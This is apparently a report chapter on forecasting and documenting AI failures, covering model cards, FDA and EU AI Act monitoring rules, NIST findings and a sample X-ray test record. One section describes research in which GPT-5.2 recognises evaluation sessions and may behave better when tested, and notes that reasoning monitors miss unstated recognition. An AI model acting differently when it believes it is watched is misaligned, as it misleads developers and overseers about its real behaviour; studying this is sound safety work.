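In hospitals, a model can change the data used to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a case and the alert more likely to look correct. The researchers doubt that this had a large effect, since the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change and all four health systems had already used alerts from the model's first version.

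### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better in a test than with real users if it can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of sessions as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

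A model that can recognise a test may not do so while working on it, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In tests of deception and cheating, this reasoning mentioned that the model might be in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of sessions, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The monitors also classified these thoughts as affecting the model's decisions more often in the tests than in replays. A developer who relied on such tests could therefore underestimate how often the model misbehaves in use.

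Replays largely avoid the problem: their rates of test recognition are within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. But this experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might notice the difference in style. Searching the written reasoning also can't detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

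### Repairs that remove the predicted failure

A forecast can also turn out wrong because the developer acted on it. Suppose a replay predicts 50 invented references per 100,000 replies, the developer retrains the model, and the rate after release is 5. The forecast was ten times too high for the released model but may have been right for the version tested. If the developer had cancelled the release instead, nobody could have checked the forecast. Published comparisons of forecast and actual rates therefore cover only models that someone considered good enough to release.

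Repairs can also make a test less informative, because a model trained on the prompts that exposed a failure may learn to handle those prompts while still failing on others. On OpenAI's challenging prompts about non-violent crime, the share of unsafe answers fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, but in real conversations the rate only fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues don't give the reason, but repairs that work mainly on known prompts would produce this pattern. A developer can reduce the risk of being misled by making a new forecast after each repair, using conversations that weren't used in the repair.

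## How tests and monitoring are documented

People can check a forecast of failures later only if the developer recorded which version of the model it covered, which data it came from and what counted as a failure. Developers put these details in model cards, system cards and files for regulators. Most of these documents cover anticipated groups of inputs better than unusual inputs.

### Model cards and system cards

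Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

The factors are groups of people, instruments or surroundings that could affect the model's performance. For the X-ray classifier, they might include age group and type of scanner. The metrics section covers decision thresholds and how the developer estimated uncertainty. The quantitative analyses give results for each factor and for combinations, such as patients over 80 on a portable scanner. These are slices that the developer chose by hand, so a card can leave out the most important slice, such as collapsed lungs without a chest tube, because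 nobody thought of it. The format has no section for outlier detection, although a developer could describe it under caveats.

Many developers filled in only part of the model card. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that developers completed the training section most often. The sections they most often left empty included evaluation and limitations, where a reader would look for failure patterns. The study covers an earlier period and mostly small projects, so it provides little evidence about the largest companies.

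The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large models out of 100 for the information they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies. Developers disclosed especially little about how people use the models after release and what effects the models have. Outsiders would need this information to compare test results with real failures.

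Developers of language models also publish system cards, which are longer reports on a model's safety tests and safeguards. To learn about failure patterns, readers need the sample size behind each figure. If a card reports that 99% of replies to a set of 200 harmful requests were safe, the true share of unsafe replies to such requests could be about 0.3% to 3.6%. With 20,000 requests, the range would be about 0.9% to 1.1%. Repeating the same 200 requests a hundred times would not narrow the range as much, because answers to the same request tend to be similar.

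The reader also needs to know how the developer chose the requests, how accurate the judge was, and whether some types of request scored well below the 99%. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations are more useful than most such figures because they can be checked against later measurements.

### The FDA's papers on medical devices

American regulators have to deal with a model that changes after they have reviewed it. If a manufacturer retrained the X-ray classifier on images from new scanners, it might need a new application to the FDA. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

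- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on portable X-rays
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The protocol is a useful test record because the manufacturer sets the standard before it sees the new version's results. But it covers only changes that the manufacturer makes to the model. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the inputs change and the plan may not apply.

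The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals with such changes more directly. It recommends reporting performance for relevant groups of patients, with confidence intervals, describes what a plan for monitoring performance after release should contain, and includes an example model card for a device. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including which measures to use, where the data should come from, and what should trigger a closer look or a response. Neither document imposes a duty on manufacturers. The request suggests that the FDA still considered these practical questions open eight months after the draft.

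### The EU's technical file and monitoring plan

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system and sell it or put it into service under their own name. Providers of high-risk systems must keep a technical file. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, which include the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Outlier detection appears there only as a way to clean training data, so a provider could complete the list without testing whether the system recognises unusual inputs.

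The file must also contain a plan for post-market monitoring. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the legal definition, which covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs to correct or prevent something immediately. Article 72 requires providers to gather and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 73 separately requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health that the system caused directly or indirectly.

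A monitoring plan could deal with failures long before they become serious incidents. If the X-ray classifier misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube and a radiologist corrects the error each time, no patient is harmed and there may be nothing to report. The pattern would still appear in the monitoring data if the hospital recorded the corrections and passed them on.

The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The template is voluntary, according to the regulation's introduction, but the plan is still mandatory and still part of the technical file. The Commission had proposed dropping the binding template to give providers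 more flexibility. A hospital supplier and a bank can therefore monitor different things, but regulators may receive plans that are hard to compare.

The same regulation covers cases where a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, for instance by giving it a new purpose. The original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

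### Whom Article 72 binds now

The dates are confusing because the regulation postponed some of the rules for high-risk systems and left others where they were.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and voluntary template for the monitoring plan |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement |
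| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 72 is in a later chapter, so, read on its own, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

But Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, which are defined in Section 1 of Chapter III. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the postponement includes these classification rules. The regulation also postponed Section 2, which contains the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards or they are intended for public authorities. The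 regulation doesn't give a separate date for Article 72, so its effect has to be inferred. The most coherent reading is that it binds few if any providers today and will start to matter in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for regulated products.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, instead lists the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents as binding since 2 August 2026 for providers of regulated products. This has a basis in the text. The original Act delayed the classification of such products, together with all "corresponding obligations", until August 2027. The new wording delays only the three sections of Chapter III, so the monitoring duty appears to start a year earlier than originally planned, even though the classification now starts a year later. A provider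 would then have to monitor whether its system met requirements that did not yet apply, which was probably not the intention. The European Commission's 2025 notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, also gives August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, but it predates the postponement.

Enforcement is unlikely to settle the question soon. When FPF published its timeline in the summer of 2026, only five countries had formally told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, and three more had done so provisionally.

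For the X-ray classifier, which is a medical device, the difference may be small in practice, because European medical device law has its own rules on monitoring after sale. The exemption for older systems could matter more. If the manufacturer sells the first unit in 2027, it can keep selling the same model after August 2028 without meeting the Act's high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The Act doesn't specify whether retraining counts as such a change. If it does, a manufacturer that retrains the model to fix a failure pattern would have to meet all the high-risk rules, which it could avoid by leaving the fault alone.

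### What operators report is missing

Laws and guidance can require a monitoring plan, but many organisations don't know what to put in it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the difficulties of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with researchers, companies and government agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by theme.

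Four of the gaps they describe affect almost every method for detecting drift or failures:

- **Baselines.** Participants asked whether anyone had measured a system's normal performance before monitoring began.
- **Thresholds.** Even with a baseline, operators need to decide how large a deviation should trigger a review or a correction.
- **Labels.** Correct answers from live use are often late, expensive or unavailable.
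- **Plans.** Participants found it unclear what an organisation should do once it detects an anomaly.

Suppose the X-ray classifier's outlier detector flags 24 of today's 300 X-rays, or 8%. Without a baseline, the hospital can't tell whether this is unusual. If it knows that the detector normally flags 5.3% of X-rays, it can calculate that chance alone would produce 24 or more flags on about 3% of days, or once a month. Whether that justifies an investigation depends on the threshold. Checking whether the model misclassified the 24 X-rays requires labels, and taking the model out of use requires someone with the authority to do so.

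Participants also complained that operators rarely record the uncertainty of their monitoring results. One called it "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Others asked how to keep documents up to date when suppliers release new versions quickly. The report cites Cattell and colleagues, who name the lack of a standard for model cards as an obstacle to reporting flaws. AI incident databases have a similar problem because each uses its own criteria.

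Information also gets lost between companies. The 2024 edition of the transparency index, which Rao and colleagues quote, found that developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies that deploy the models tell them. A hospital might see the same error every week without it appearing in the manufacturer's monitoring.

The NIST report is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how common they are. The organisers invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, worked from notes instead of recordings, and counted comments and papers rather than organisations. The report also focuses on generative AI. But its findings resemble those of the two reviews by Naveed and colleagues, which used different sources.

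### A sample test record

A short test record can cover all four gaps. The example below is for the X-ray classifier and uses invented figures. Hospital A supplied the training data, and hospital B is about to install the model. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals unless the record gives another confidence level.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, for adults; a radiologist reads every X-ray afterwards |
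| Test data | Version 2026-06: 2,000 X-rays drawn at random from hospital A, April to June 2026, none used in training |
| Labelling rule | Two radiologists, with a third if they disagree; "possible pneumonia" doesn't count as pneumonia |
| Overall accuracy | 1,840 of 2,000 correct: 92% (91% to 93%) |
| Weakest known slice | Collapsed lungs without a chest tube: 24 of 60 found, 40% (29% to 53%). With a tube: 171 of 180, 95% (91% to 97%) |
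| Outlier detector | Energy score, T = 1; flags anything above −4.1, a threshold that accepted 95% of 1,000 separate normal X-rays |
| False alarms | 106 of the 2,000 test X-rays flagged: 5.3% (4.3% to 6.3%) |
| Outliers caught | Knees and hands: 291 of 300, 97% (94% to 98%). Tuberculosis: 63 of 150, 42% (34% to 50%) |
| Drift test | Monthly chi-squared test on the predicted classes; alarm if p is below 0.004 |
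| Known gaps | No children, no images from hospital B's portable scanners, no test of changed diagnostic rules |
| Response to one flag | The system hides the model's answer and sends the X-ray to a radiologist within an hour |
| Response to many flags | If the detector flags more than 10% of a day's X-rays, or the drift test raises an alarm, the imaging team checks the scanners and software within two days. If it finds no cause, radiologists label 200 random X-rays. If the whole interval for accuracy is below 90%, the head of radiology switches the model off |
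| Forecast | At hospital B, from January to March 2027, version 2.1 will be right on 78% to 90% of 400 random X-rays (90% confidence). It will find fewer than 60% of collapsed lungs without a tube |
| Check | Radiologists at hospital B label the 400 X-rays, and all confirmed collapsed lungs, by 30 April 2027 under the same rule |

The record lists the weakest slice directly below the overall accuracy, where an emergency department would notice it. The detector misses more than half of the tuberculosis cases, so a patient who isn't flagged may still have a disease that is not on the model's list.

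The drift threshold of 0.004 is a 5% significance level divided by twelve, the Bonferroni correction for twelve tests a year. The daily limit of 10% is also strict, because with 300 X-rays a day and a normal flag rate of 5.3%, the daily rate would exceed 10% by chance less than once a year.

The labelling rule matters most when someone checks the forecast. If hospital B counted every possible pneumonia as a case, as Mount Sinai's labelling program did, measured accuracy could fall even though the model worked as before. The version number also matters for this check. If the manufacturer adds training images of untreated collapsed lungs in January and installs version 2.2, the forecast no longer describes the model in use. The hospital can still test the forecast by running version 2.1 on the same labelled X-rays, and running both versions shows how much the repair helped.

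One wrong forecast is little evidence that a developer's ranges are too narrow, since a 90% confidence range should be wrong one time in ten. But if four out of ten such forecasts were wrong, the ranges would almost certainly be too narrow, because well-judged ranges would miss four or more times in ten only about 1% of the time.

### The case against heavy documentation

Participants in the NIST workshops described monitoring as expensive. Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to hire qualified staff, and that one participant had seen an employer take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual review for research on people. Paperwork takes time away from finding failures. This affects small companies most, so the EU regulation lets them and somewhat larger companies submit a simplified technical file.

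For the sample record, however, most of the work is labeling. If each radiologist needs two minutes per X-ray, two readings of 2,000 X-rays take 133 hours, and checking the forecast on 400 takes another 27. Writing down the results might take a day, so a manufacturer that has already done the test saves little time by leaving out the sample size or the interval. The objection is stronger against long files that repeat general policies, or against requiring the same work for a harmless product. Workshop participants also disagreed about how far a common format can go, since the right measures depend on the use, but a version number and a sample size are meaningful for any system.

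Trade secrets are a reason to limit who sees a record. Participants noted that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. A list of known weaknesses could help competitors, and publishing the threshold of a detector that screens for attacks could help attackers evade it. A company can avoid most of these problems by showing the full record to regulators and customers and publishing a shorter version. The EU's technical file works this way, since it is written for authorities and the bodies that assess products. But independent researchers then see less. The study of device recalls, for example, could compare tested and untested products only because the FDA publishes summaries.

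Privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful details are often the most revealing. A monitoring log of individual X-rays contains patient data, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even timestamps in an incident report could help someone identify a user. A published entry about a very small slice, such as one 91-year-old with a collapsed lung, could also identify the patient, whereas a count of 24 in 60 would not.

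Some failure patterns can only be found with sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. The European Union's regulation now allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they apply strict safeguards. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first. Nobody can then repeat the original test, so the counts and intervals in the record may be the only evidence of how large the problem was.
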